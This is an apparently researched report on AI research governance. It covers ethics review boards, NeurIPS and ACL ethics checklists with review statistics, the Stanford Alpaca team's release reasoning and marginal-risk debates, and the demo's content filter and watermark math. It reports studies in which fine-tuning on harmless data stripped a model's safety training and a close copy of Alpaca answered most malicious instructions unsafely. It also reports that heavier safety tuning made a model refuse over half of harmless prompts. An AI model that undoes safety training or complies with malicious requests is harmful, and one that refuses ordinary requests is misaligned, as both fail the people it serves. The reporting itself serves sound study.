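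Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called the letter condemning Kilcher, an independent researcher, "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The signatories acknowledged that the AI community lacked norms for responsible development and deployment, but thought this case clear enough to condemn anyway. A standing board could have given Kilcher an agreed rule to consult beforehand and a procedure for answering the charge, neither of which he had. The letter may have deterred others from similar projects, but it had no effect on the copies people had already downloaded.

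### Whether advice is enough

An advisory board can help only if developers consult it. The ESR avoids this problem by making participation compulsory, although its recommendation does not bind HAI. The requirement seems to matter, because 37% of the surveyed researchers whose projects the panel had cleared without a response said they would take part again only if they had to. The board proposed by Liang and colleagues could not have required developers to consult it.

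There is some demand for voluntary ethics advice. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that many of the security researchers interviewed wanted a body for their whole field that could answer ethical questions while they were still designing a study. Some complained that existing review mostly reacts to work already done. It was unclear, however, who would start, staff or pay for such a body.

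The ESR's record also gives some support for a veto. At least one panelist wanted to block several projects, yet the panel eventually recommended every proposal. The published results do not make clear whether the researchers resolved the concerns or the panel settled for too little. Eleven researchers, most of those who discussed the matter in interviews, agreed to some degree that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Five of them strongly preferred that the panel first work with the applicants on revisions.

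Others, mainly engineers, worried that a panel with a veto would block research on important questions because of harms that might never happen. A medical researcher objected that an institutional review board would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, but the ESR would face no such consequences, so it was unclear how much authority it should have. The same objection would apply to a board that could veto a model's release. It would need to answer for the releases it allowed as well as those it stopped.

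The ESR led some researchers to change their projects without ever blocking one, so a board can matter without being binding. The claim that only a binding board would matter is more convincing for the release of weights. Liang and colleagues relied on publicity to make developers take their board's advice seriously, which would work best on a company that expected to return with its next model. A student team that publishes a single model has less to lose by ignoring the advice.

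To make a binding decision, a reviewer must also control something the developer needs. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), but a conference controls only its own programme. A funder has more influence because it could hold back part of a grant, or the last block of computer time, until a panel had seen test results from the finished model. This would combine the ESR's control over funding with the later timing of the board that Liang and colleagues proposed. It could work for a project as expensive as BLOOM, but it would not affect a team that could pay for its own fine-tuning, or someone like Kilcher who worked outside a university.

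## Ethics checks at conferences

Most academic AI researchers want major conferences to accept their papers, so organisers can attach ethical conditions to acceptance. NeurIPS has done this since 2020, when it required authors to include a statement on their work's effects on society and set up an ethics review for papers that worried its reviewers. In 2021 it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. NeurIPS (2021) wanted authors to prepare their answers while writing the paper, and gave disinformation, surveillance and the environmental cost of training huge models as examples of harms to consider.

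### A paper's route through NeurIPS

Suppose a university group submits a paper about a language model it has trained. Under the 2026 procedure, the paper can go through five steps:

1. The authors answer a checklist of 16 questions and attach it to the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before anyone reviews them.
2. Technical reviewers assess the research. Any of them can flag the paper for a possible breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, as can the area chair, who oversees the reviews.
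3. Ethics reviewers assess the flagged paper. The guidelines that NeurIPS gives them ask whether the concern is valid, whether there are others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks. Ethics reviewers can recommend further measures or conclude that there is no problem.
4. The authors read the comments and can respond. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the comments in their own discussion.
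5. The area chair and more senior chairs decide whether to accept the paper.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When the chairs rejected papers for ethical reasons in the past, they gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

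Ethical problems can also lower a paper's score in the ordinary review. Technical reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6, and the handbook lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the reasons for giving a 1. A paper could therefore be rejected partly for ethical reasons without appearing in any count of ethical rejections.

Under the Code of Ethics, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control its use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The code also encourages authors to share weights and other materials so that outsiders can examine them. These aims can conflict, because authors who share the weights give up control over the model's use. The conference doesn't require authors to publish weights, however. Under the checklist guidelines, they can let others verify results through a hosted model or one open only to registered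 users.

### What happens if the answer is no

Question 11 of the checklist is about "safeguards in place for responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse". It gives pretrained language models as an example, so it would apply to both Alpaca and BLOOM. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and can add a sentence or two of justification.

Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and under the NeurIPS guidelines neither "no" nor "n/a" is generally grounds for rejection. An "n/a" can mean that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, so without a justification a reviewer cannot tell whether the authors considered their model harmless or did not know.

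Answering "no" on the NeurIPS checklist mainly draws attention. Technical reviewers, chairs and ethics reviewers can all see the answers, and a reviewer who thinks the model is dangerous can flag the paper. NeurIPS also publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can see the answers too.

Reviewers may learn little about a model's safety from a "yes". The guidelines list usage rules and access restrictions as examples of safeguards. BigScience could have answered "yes" because BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, and the Alpaca team could have because only people with LLaMA could use Alpaca's weights. Authors do not have to show that a safeguard works. The guidelines describe effective safeguards as hard to provide and call for a good-faith effort.

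### The checklist at ACL conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several of the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). They share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which based its Responsible NLP Research checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It also drew on two earlier checklists, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility. Authors use the checklist to report how they collected and annotated their data, how they trained and tested their models, how much computing they used and what effects the work might have.

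ACL reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review, but ACL Rolling Review tries to keep minor omissions out of that process. The organisers complain in the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that many reviewers flag papers for an incomplete checklist or a missing ethics section. Neither justifies a full ethics review, and the ethics section is optional. A reviewer should flag a specific ethical problem and explain it briefly.

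False answers can have more serious consequences than incomplete ones. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, a paper with incorrect or misleading answers may be rejected without review. EMNLP, an ACL conference, began publishing the checklists of accepted papers in 2025, and later ACL conferences were to do the same. Users of a released model can then compare the authors' answers with the model's behaviour.

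NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, published figures for its 2021 ethics review. It asked technical reviewers to consider a set of ethics questions for every paper and explain any flags. NAACL sent 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions (8%) to its ethics committee, whose chairs first removed papers that reviewers seemed to have flagged by mistake. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that the conference accepted seven papers on conditions. For most of these, it wanted the authors to clarify how they had conducted research on human subjects and what an IRB had approved. So the conference mostly repeated an IRB's questions about participants rather than asking what strangers might do with a published system.

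### How often ethics review changes a decision

The NeurIPS organisers' own accounts give these figures.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Accepted on ethical conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reached ethics review | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | Not reported | Not reported |
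| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | Not reported | Not reported |

*The Ethics Board* (2021), a Computational Complexity blog post that quotes the organisers, reports the 2020 outcomes. VentureBeat (2020) also reported the four rejections. That year, ethics reviewers saw only papers that had already received strong technical reviews. Among the seven conditional acceptances, some authors had to discuss risks more clearly and others had to remove a problematic dataset.

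The blog's author accepted that there could be good reasons for the four rejections, but could not tell what criteria the reviewers had used. He warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting a paper because reviewers disliked its question or result. NeurIPS has since published its Code of Ethics, which partly addresses his concerns. Outsiders still can't easily check how reviewers apply the code, because NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews.

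In 2021 the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that they wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. This larger pool helps explain why ethics review affected the decision on 11 of 13 papers in 2020 but only nine of 265 in 2021. Eight of those nine were accepted on conditions and eventually appeared. The chairs rejected the ninth because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which joined the process late, ten papers were flagged and one was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

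The organisers' figures for papers flagged in 2022 conflict. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counts 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in total. A year later NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112, a total of 474, without explaining the difference. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 dataset papers and considered four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They left the final decisions to the track's chairs, and the paper does not report those decisions.

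The share of papers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, and in the datasets track it fell from 25% to 11%. The 2023 organisers saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. This is weak evidence, because the rate also depends on what reviewers choose to flag. The organisers also noted that the number of main-track papers flagged for discrimination and bias rose from 47 to 122. Some of that rise may come from a change to the review form, which in 2023 began requiring reviewers to name a concern when they flagged a paper.

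NeurIPS does not appear to have published counts of flagged papers since then, although the conference has grown quickly. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions. If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 main-track rate, NeurIPS would have to arrange about 690 ethics reviews. In 2026 the organisers asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July.

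### How reliably reviewers find problems

A paper that nobody flags usually gets no ethics review, so the process depends on technical reviewers noticing a problem. A 2021 experiment shows how inconsistently they do this. NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers got flags from both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the reviewers did better than chance. Even so, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of a flag from the other.

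Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers flagged papers merely for presenting results badly. Others failed to flag papers on generating faces or voices, and papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The chairs found some of these late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. In 2022 the organisers searched again, and also had to check 115 flagged main-track papers for which reviewers had named no type of problem. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them.

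The ethics reviewers often disagreed with each other. In 2021, two reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers. Based on the percentages Bengio and colleagues report, both reviewers saw a problem in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%.

These reviews also give some evidence of how well authors discuss their work's risks. For 82% of the papers with two reviews, at least one ethics reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue, but in 43% of those cases the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately. Ethics reviewers also found it hard to judge this from the checklist and the passages it pointed to, and often had to read the whole paper. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%). Because reviewers had already singled out these papers, the results do not show how carefully authors in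 general complete the checklist.

If a paper about a model planned for release is not flagged when it should be, it may never reach an ethics specialist. Flagging a paper may not change much either. Models that could generate convincing fake content were among the most common concerns in 2021, but in many cases ethics reviewers asked only for a fuller discussion. They sometimes recommended extra experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code. Such limits are the closest a conference comes to reviewing a release, but they are of little use if the authors have already published everything.

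### Why the review comes too late for the weights

Authors have often published everything by the time a conference finishes its review. NeurIPS allows them to post a paper under their own names on a preprint server, a personal website or social media before the review ends. The organisers want authors to be able to establish the date of their work and share it promptly. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has rules for releasing a risky model, but none that make authors wait for the conference's decision.

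Conference review can come long after a model's release. The Stanford team announced Alpaca in a blog post in March 2023 and published the weights on 13 April. If the team had also sent a paper to a conference with the calendar that NeurIPS planned for 2025, technical reviewers would have received it on 29 May, more than six weeks after the weights became public. The team would have had a decision on 18 September, 16 weeks later. Ethics reviewers would have started between those dates, since they can begin only after a technical reviewer has flagged the paper. In 2026, their main review period began on 6 July.

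By then the chairs could have required a better account of Alpaca's risks or rejected the paper, but they could not have recalled the model. NeurIPS can also act after publication, by withdrawing a paper's published status, telling the authors' universities about a violation or imposing sanctions at future conferences. The threat of these penalties might make authors more careful before a release, but it would matter less to a team that had only written a blog post, because there would be no conference paper to withdraw.

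A conference could ask authors to keep the weights of high-risk models private until the ethics review is over. This would give reviewers a chance to influence the release, but it would also delay many harmless models for months. Reviewers would first have to agree on which models were high-risk, and the 2021 experiment suggests they would often disagree. Authors in a hurry could still release a model without submitting a paper.

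### Whether checklists change research earlier

In response to the problem of timing, the organisers argue that a checklist can influence researchers long before anyone reviews their paper. In its 2022 guidelines, NeurIPS encourages authors to look at the checklist early because it "likely will positively influence the way you do your research". A group that expected a question about safeguards might add some before publishing its model. Bengio and colleagues likewise say they aim to prompt reflection rather than police submissions.

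There is good evidence that ethics review changes papers. The eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 had to be revised, and other authors told the organisers that the comments had helped them. But these changes came after the research was done, and they do not show that anyone planned a project or a release differently.

Some researchers will also voluntarily accept help with the checklist. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tested a tool that used a language model to check papers against the checklist, and authors submitted 234 papers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Volunteers are probably more conscientious than average, though, and the tool could only help researchers who had a paper to check.

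Luccioni and colleagues make the stronger claim that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started similar reviews and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. This would matter because an internal review can act before a release. But they were describing the influence of a process they ran, and they give no details. If they meant Stanford's ESR, NeurIPS may have encouraged its founders but was probably not the only cause, since the founders trace the idea to a rejected grant application.

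Percy Liang, one of Alpaca's makers, was a NeurIPS program chair in 2021 and co-wrote the retrospective with Bengio, so he had seen which ethical problems reviewers raised and how the chairs dealt with them. That experience may have made the Alpaca team more cautious, but its effect is hard to separate from the influence of Liang's 2022 writing on release norms and Meta's terms for LLaMA, which the team had to consider.

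## How the Alpaca team decided to release its model

In their announcement of 13 March 2023, Taori and colleagues explained why they were releasing Alpaca. They considered the training method, the data and code, the weights and the public demo in turn. Most of their reasoning depends on how cheap and simple the model was to make.

### How the team made Alpaca

In early 2023 university researchers had no easily accessible model that came close to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models. To build one, a group needed a strong base model and a large set of instructions with good answers. Meta had just provided a base model, LLaMA. For the examples, the Alpaca team simplified self-instruct, a published method in which an existing model writes them. The work had four steps:

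1. The team took 175 tasks, with answers, that the self-instruct researchers had collected from human writers.
2. It put three of these tasks at a time into a prompt and had text-davinci-003 continue the list up to 20.
3. It repeated this until it had 52,002 different instructions with answers, for which OpenAI charged less than $500.
4. It fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on all the examples, using less than $100 of computing time.

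*Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the prompt from step 2. The team asked for varied verbs and types of task, instructions of one or two sentences in English, and answers under 100 words. It set no rule about harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) still found 1,902 examples that deal with safety, less than 4% of the total, by searching for certain phrases. The team wrote in its datasheet, Stanford's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, that a few answers might be inappropriate but that it had found no offensive ones in preliminary testing.

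### What the team tested

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. The instructions given to the models covered everyday uses such as email, social media and office software. The students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

Alpaca won 90 of 179 comparisons with text-davinci-003, or 50.3%. The standard error of that share is √(0.503 × 0.497 / 179), about 3.7 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 43% to 58%. Alpaca could therefore have been somewhat worse or somewhat better than text-davinci-003.

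The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that the comparisons were independent and that the judges were typical users, although the judges had built one of the two models. It also leaves out differences between training runs. Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* notes that the team had trained only one model of each size and so did not know how much the results might vary.

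The comparison measured how helpful the answers were, not how Alpaca responded to requests for help with fraud, and the model card lists no safety test. The team also tried the model informally and published some of its failures. Alpaca gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974, and wrote fluent misinformation on request.

Taori and colleagues said they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that Alpaca was not ready for general use. They planned to evaluate it further with HELM, a set of tests for language models, and listed red teaming, auditing and adaptive testing as future work. They decided to release the method, data and code before the main safety tests had been done.

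The Alpaca team published a model card and a datasheet, and copies of the project's repository contain both. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Stanford Alpaca*, last updated in March 2026, records neither.

### What later safety tests found

Later in 2023 Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, helped test a close copy of it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca's data. They then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request to list ways of making money illegally. They read the first 50 replies and judged 44 unsafe. The original Alpaca might have scored differently, since the copy was trained on fewer examples with a fine-tuning method that used less computing power.

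The wording of a request also affected how safe the response was. The copy tended to answer safely when the researchers asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it could still produce an unsafe answer when they told it to write an argument for the claim. A tester who only asked questions could therefore have thought the model was safer than it was.

Bianchi and colleagues also tried to make the model safer by adding between 100 and 2,000 malicious instructions with safe replies to the training examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 made the model much less harmful without a clear loss of quality. With 2,000, it became overcautious on more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts, which included a question about where to shoot a photo.

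The Alpaca team could have afforded a remedy of this size, although Bianchi and colleagues knew of no open dataset for this purpose and had to build their own. It would have protected people who used the team's weights as published, but anyone training a new model from the recipe could have left out the safety examples.

In the same experiments, with ChatGPT as the judge, the copy beat text-davinci-003 on about 30% of 300 instructions, well below the students' 50%. The two comparisons used different judges, instructions and models, so the lower figure does not refute the students' result, but it does show that a single comparison can establish little about a model's quality.

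Other researchers found a different problem with Alpaca's data. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models*, they took a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's examples, after removing the 1,902 that dealt with safety. The remaining examples were ordinary and harmless, but the model still lost part of its safety training. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) later reported that about 100 carefully selected harmless examples were enough to make a model produce harmful answers easily.

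Taori and colleagues did not discuss this risk, which could not have affected Alpaca because the original LLaMA had no such training to remove. Withholding the data would probably have done little to reduce the risk, since many other harmless datasets could have the same effect.

### The reasons for releasing each part

The team first considered the effects of publishing its training recipe. Doing so would reveal that a small group could build a capable model cheaply, which would help more people, including malicious ones, to do the same. But it might also prompt a quick defensive response, especially from academics, who would now have a model on which to study safety. Taori and colleagues concluded that the benefits to research outweighed the risks.

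The Alpaca team considered the data, the training code and the weights together. They thought releasing these would add "minimal further risk" because they were already publishing the recipe, which was simple. The release would also let researchers repeat each other's experiments and compare results using the same materials. The demo raised separate concerns about spam, fraud and disinformation, so the team added safeguards.

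A Stanford graduate published his own version within weeks, which is good evidence that the recipe was easy to follow. People also seem to have learned something new from the announcement. Willison had wondered how difficult and expensive it would be to make LLaMA follow instructions, and wrote that the team had now answered that.

The claim about the data is weaker. The data let people follow the recipe without buying tens of thousands of answers from OpenAI, which could close the account of a customer who broke its terms. The $500 saved would hardly matter to an organised group of fraudsters, but it might matter to a person acting alone. OpenAI also lost a chance to notice either of them.

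### Why the order of release matters

In its argument about the weights, the team compares the risk after their release with the risk when only the recipe is public. For example, if publishing either the recipe or the weights alone would add 9 units of risk, and publishing both would add 10, then whichever was published second would add only 1.

The total is 10 regardless of the order. A team that looks only at its latest step can therefore call almost any asset harmless once it has published a close substitute. To judge the whole project, it has to weigh all the benefits against all 10 units.

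Taori and colleagues asked whether publishing the recipe was justified before they considered the rest of the release. But they supported their judgement with a few general sentences and did not estimate the risk. They used their most specific argument, that the recipe was simple, for the assets they expected to add the least risk.

Meta's release of LLaMA reduced the additional risk of releasing Alpaca, and Alpaca's release did the same for the next cheap model that followed instructions. Each team could correctly say that its own release added little risk, even if the releases together had made fraud much easier.

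### A fuller test of marginal risk

Percy Liang, who helped make Alpaca, later co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more demanding method for assessing such releases. The method has six steps, to be repeated for each type of misuse. The table compares these steps with the reasoning in the Alpaca announcement, published almost a year earlier.

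| Step | What the assessor should establish | What the Alpaca team wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Named spam, fraud and disinformation in discussing the demo, but no particular attackers or methods |
| Existing risk | How serious the problem is without open models | Nothing specific |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws | Nothing specific |
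| Evidence of marginal risk | How much open models add, given the existing risk and defences | The data, code and weights add little to a simple recipe |
| Ease of new defences | Whether defenders can adapt | Academics might respond quickly; a watermark could help identify the demo's output |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Others could get round the safeguards once they had the weights or trained their own models |

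The gaps in the middle matter most. A new model that writes fraudulent emails may add little risk if email filters catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them, but it may add a lot if fraudsters are limited mainly by the time it takes to write convincing ones. The announcement contains no information that would help a reader judge which is the case. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined were also incomplete.

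Kapoor and colleagues' method does not always favour release. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and good defences were hard to find. They were judging the models of early 2024 and expected their answers to change as models and defences improved.

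They also said that their method alone was not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it covers only known kinds of harm. Even after a full assessment, the Alpaca team's main conclusion, that the benefits outweighed the risks, would have remained a matter of judgement.

### Disputes over the baseline

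A marginal comparison depends heavily on its baseline, the situation the assessor compares the release with. Alpaca's weights look less significant the later the baseline is.

| Baseline | What Alpaca's weights add for a user |
|---|---|
| Before LLaMA | A capable model that follows instructions and runs without a company's supervision |
| LLaMA available, but no Alpaca recipe | The ability to follow instructions reliably |
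| LLaMA and the recipe available | A saving of up to $600 and some technical work |
| LLaMA, the recipe and the data available | A saving of up to $100 and less technical work |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally supports measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but notes that the right baseline is often unclear. If developers may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

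Many critics worry that small increases in risk add up. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a long series of them could lead developers to release an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing when the risk became too high. The report recommends that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk and compare each increase with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with a developer's earlier open models as a justification for releasing new ones.

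The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If ten developers each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post first suggested that one developer's marginal risk should be roughly the total divided by the number of developers. A reader replied with an extreme example in which two developers create an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and a third raises it to 89.3%. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, but the situation is still disastrous.

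Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of at least six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, refer explicitly or implicitly to comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues considered marginal risk sensible in general, but thought that measuring it against competitors' models could increase the total danger. For example, bad health advice does more harm as more people use unsafe models, and someone could combine two models with different strengths. They also found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

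The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but says that a fixed historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A university could similarly argue that if criminals can already get a comparable model, withholding another one mainly deprives researchers of it.

That case is strongest when the comparable model is available and the university's version does not make misuse easier or more common. Naming a fixed baseline would let outsiders check this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The Alpaca team made its baseline for the weights clear by saying it assumed the recipe was public.

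The problem remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes current baselines as inconsistent, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls such a baseline a "moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

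Tse and colleagues propose that models receive more review the closer they are to the best closed models. Open models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and community oversight. Alpaca would probably have qualified for this lighter review, since OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 the day after Alpaca. Even a simplified evaluation could have included 50 malicious instructions like those Bianchi and colleagues used. Tse and colleagues also warn that comparing models at release does not establish how much harm may follow.

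### Two earlier academic releases

University researchers had made similar arguments in 2019, when OpenAI was withholding the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. A group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write fake news articles, to study how to detect them. The group found that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, and gave this as a reason to release the model. At first, the group shared the largest version only with researchers who applied. Kapoor and colleagues cite this work as an example of how language models can help defenders.

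In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University adapted Grover's code to make OpenGPT-2, their own version of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI was withholding, and published it. They argued that release was reasonable because others could also reproduce GPT-2, for an estimated $50,000.

The Alpaca team made much the same argument about its weights, but more convincingly, because far more people can spend $600 than $50,000. The Grover group could show that its model helped counter the harm it might cause, while Taori and colleagues could only hope that researchers would use Alpaca to develop defences. OpenGPT-2 also shows how releases build on each other, since its developers made another powerful text generator using code from a project meant to help detect fake text.

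### What Meta and OpenAI controlled

The Alpaca team restricted the model to academic research for three reasons: LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use, OpenAI's terms restricted what customers could build with its models' output, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Companies set the first two conditions, and the team would have had to follow them even if the model had been perfectly safe.

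OpenAI's terms, which Willison quotes, prohibited using its services to develop "foundation models or other large scale models that compete with OpenAI". The terms protected OpenAI's business and did not require the team to test Alpaca for misuse. Willison thought the project resembled, but was not quite, a classic model extraction attack, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers to many queries.

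Meta had more direct influence over the weights. Stanford's researchers said in the project's description that they would publish the weights if Meta, which created LLaMA, gave permission. They asked Meta for guidance on these weights and on versions built from larger LLaMA models. The announcement came out before the weights and does not give Meta's answer. The team later released a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which respected Meta's control over LLaMA. The announcement does not indicate that Meta was to examine how people might misuse Alpaca.

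Meta also had less control over LLaMA than its licence implied. Kapoor and colleagues use LLaMA as an example of how hard it is to enforce limits on who uses a model once its weights have circulated. Anyone with an unauthorised copy of LLaMA could combine it with the team's file just as an approved researcher could.

The team's documents give conflicting terms for using the data. The model card puts the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, while the datasheet names ODC-By. Both licences allow commercial use. The datasheet also says the data may not be used to compete commercially with OpenAI, but answers "no" when asked whether third parties had imposed restrictions. Tatsu Lab published the difference file under a non-commercial licence. Someone who downloaded only the data could easily have misunderstood what the team allowed, and an outside reader could have caught the inconsistencies before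 release.

Taori and colleagues do not mention any review by people outside the team, though one may have taken place, since a short announcement need not list everyone who was consulted. They thank the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI for its support, but do not say whether that support came through a grant that required an Ethics and Society Review. They also do not mention needing anyone's permission to publish the recipe, which they considered the riskiest part of the release.

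## The Alpaca demo and its withdrawal

The web demo was the only part of the Alpaca team's 13 March 2023 release that the team could withdraw. The team gave it a content filter, a watermark and terms of use, but closed it about a week later, partly because the filter was inadequate.

### The filter and the terms of use

According to Taori and colleagues, the filter used OpenAI's moderation service to remove content that OpenAI's usage policies defined as harmful. OpenAI supplied both the examples that taught Alpaca to follow instructions and the definition of what the demo should not produce.

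A filter like this can catch text whose wording shows that it is harmful, but it has more trouble with text that is harmful only because of how someone uses it. An email asking customers to confirm their account details may read the same whether a bank or a fraudster sends it. The filter would probably also miss ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong capital for Tanzania, because they don't look dangerous.

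The demo's terms limited it to non-commercial uses that LLaMA's licence allowed. They gave Stanford grounds to object if a company built a service on the demo, but they included no way to detect misuse, and a fraudster would have no reason to obey them.

### How the watermark works

The watermark was meant to help other people recognise Alpaca's text after it had left the demo. The team used a method from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which slightly changes how a model chooses its tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. For each new token, the program that runs the model does the following:

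1. It has the model score every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would come next.
2. It converts the previous token into a number and uses this to start a random number generator.
3. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same previous token always produces the same lists.
4. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

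The watermark's effect depends on how much choice the model has. Suppose γ is 0.25 and δ is 2, one of the settings Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested. If every token were equally likely, the bonus would raise the chance of a green token from 25% to about 71%. But after "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a 99% chance. If "Obama" were on the red list and a quarter of the remaining 1% belonged to green tokens, the model would still choose "Obama" about 97% of the time. The watermark therefore rarely changes predictable phrases, so they provide little evidence for detecting it.

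To test a passage, someone rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. They need the rule that generates the lists, but not the model. If the passage has T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in that number.

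Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, 80 of them green, and γ = 0.25. A writer who didn't know the lists would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The passage has 30 more than expected, so z is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly treat a score above 4 as a detection, which in theory wrongly flags about three in 100,000 passages by writers who don't know the lists.

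Length matters a great deal. In each row of this table, 40% of the tokens are green, as in the example.

| Tokens in the passage | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 20 | 2.4 | No |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 3.5 | No |
| 200 | 50 | 80 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 6.9 | Yes |

This was a potential problem for Alpaca, whose answers were typically short, like those in its training examples. A stronger watermark can work on short text. One example in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* has only 36 tokens, but 28 of them are green, and z is above 7. Taori and colleagues did not give their watermark settings for Alpaca, and promised only that others could detect its text "with some probability".

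### How reliable the watermark was

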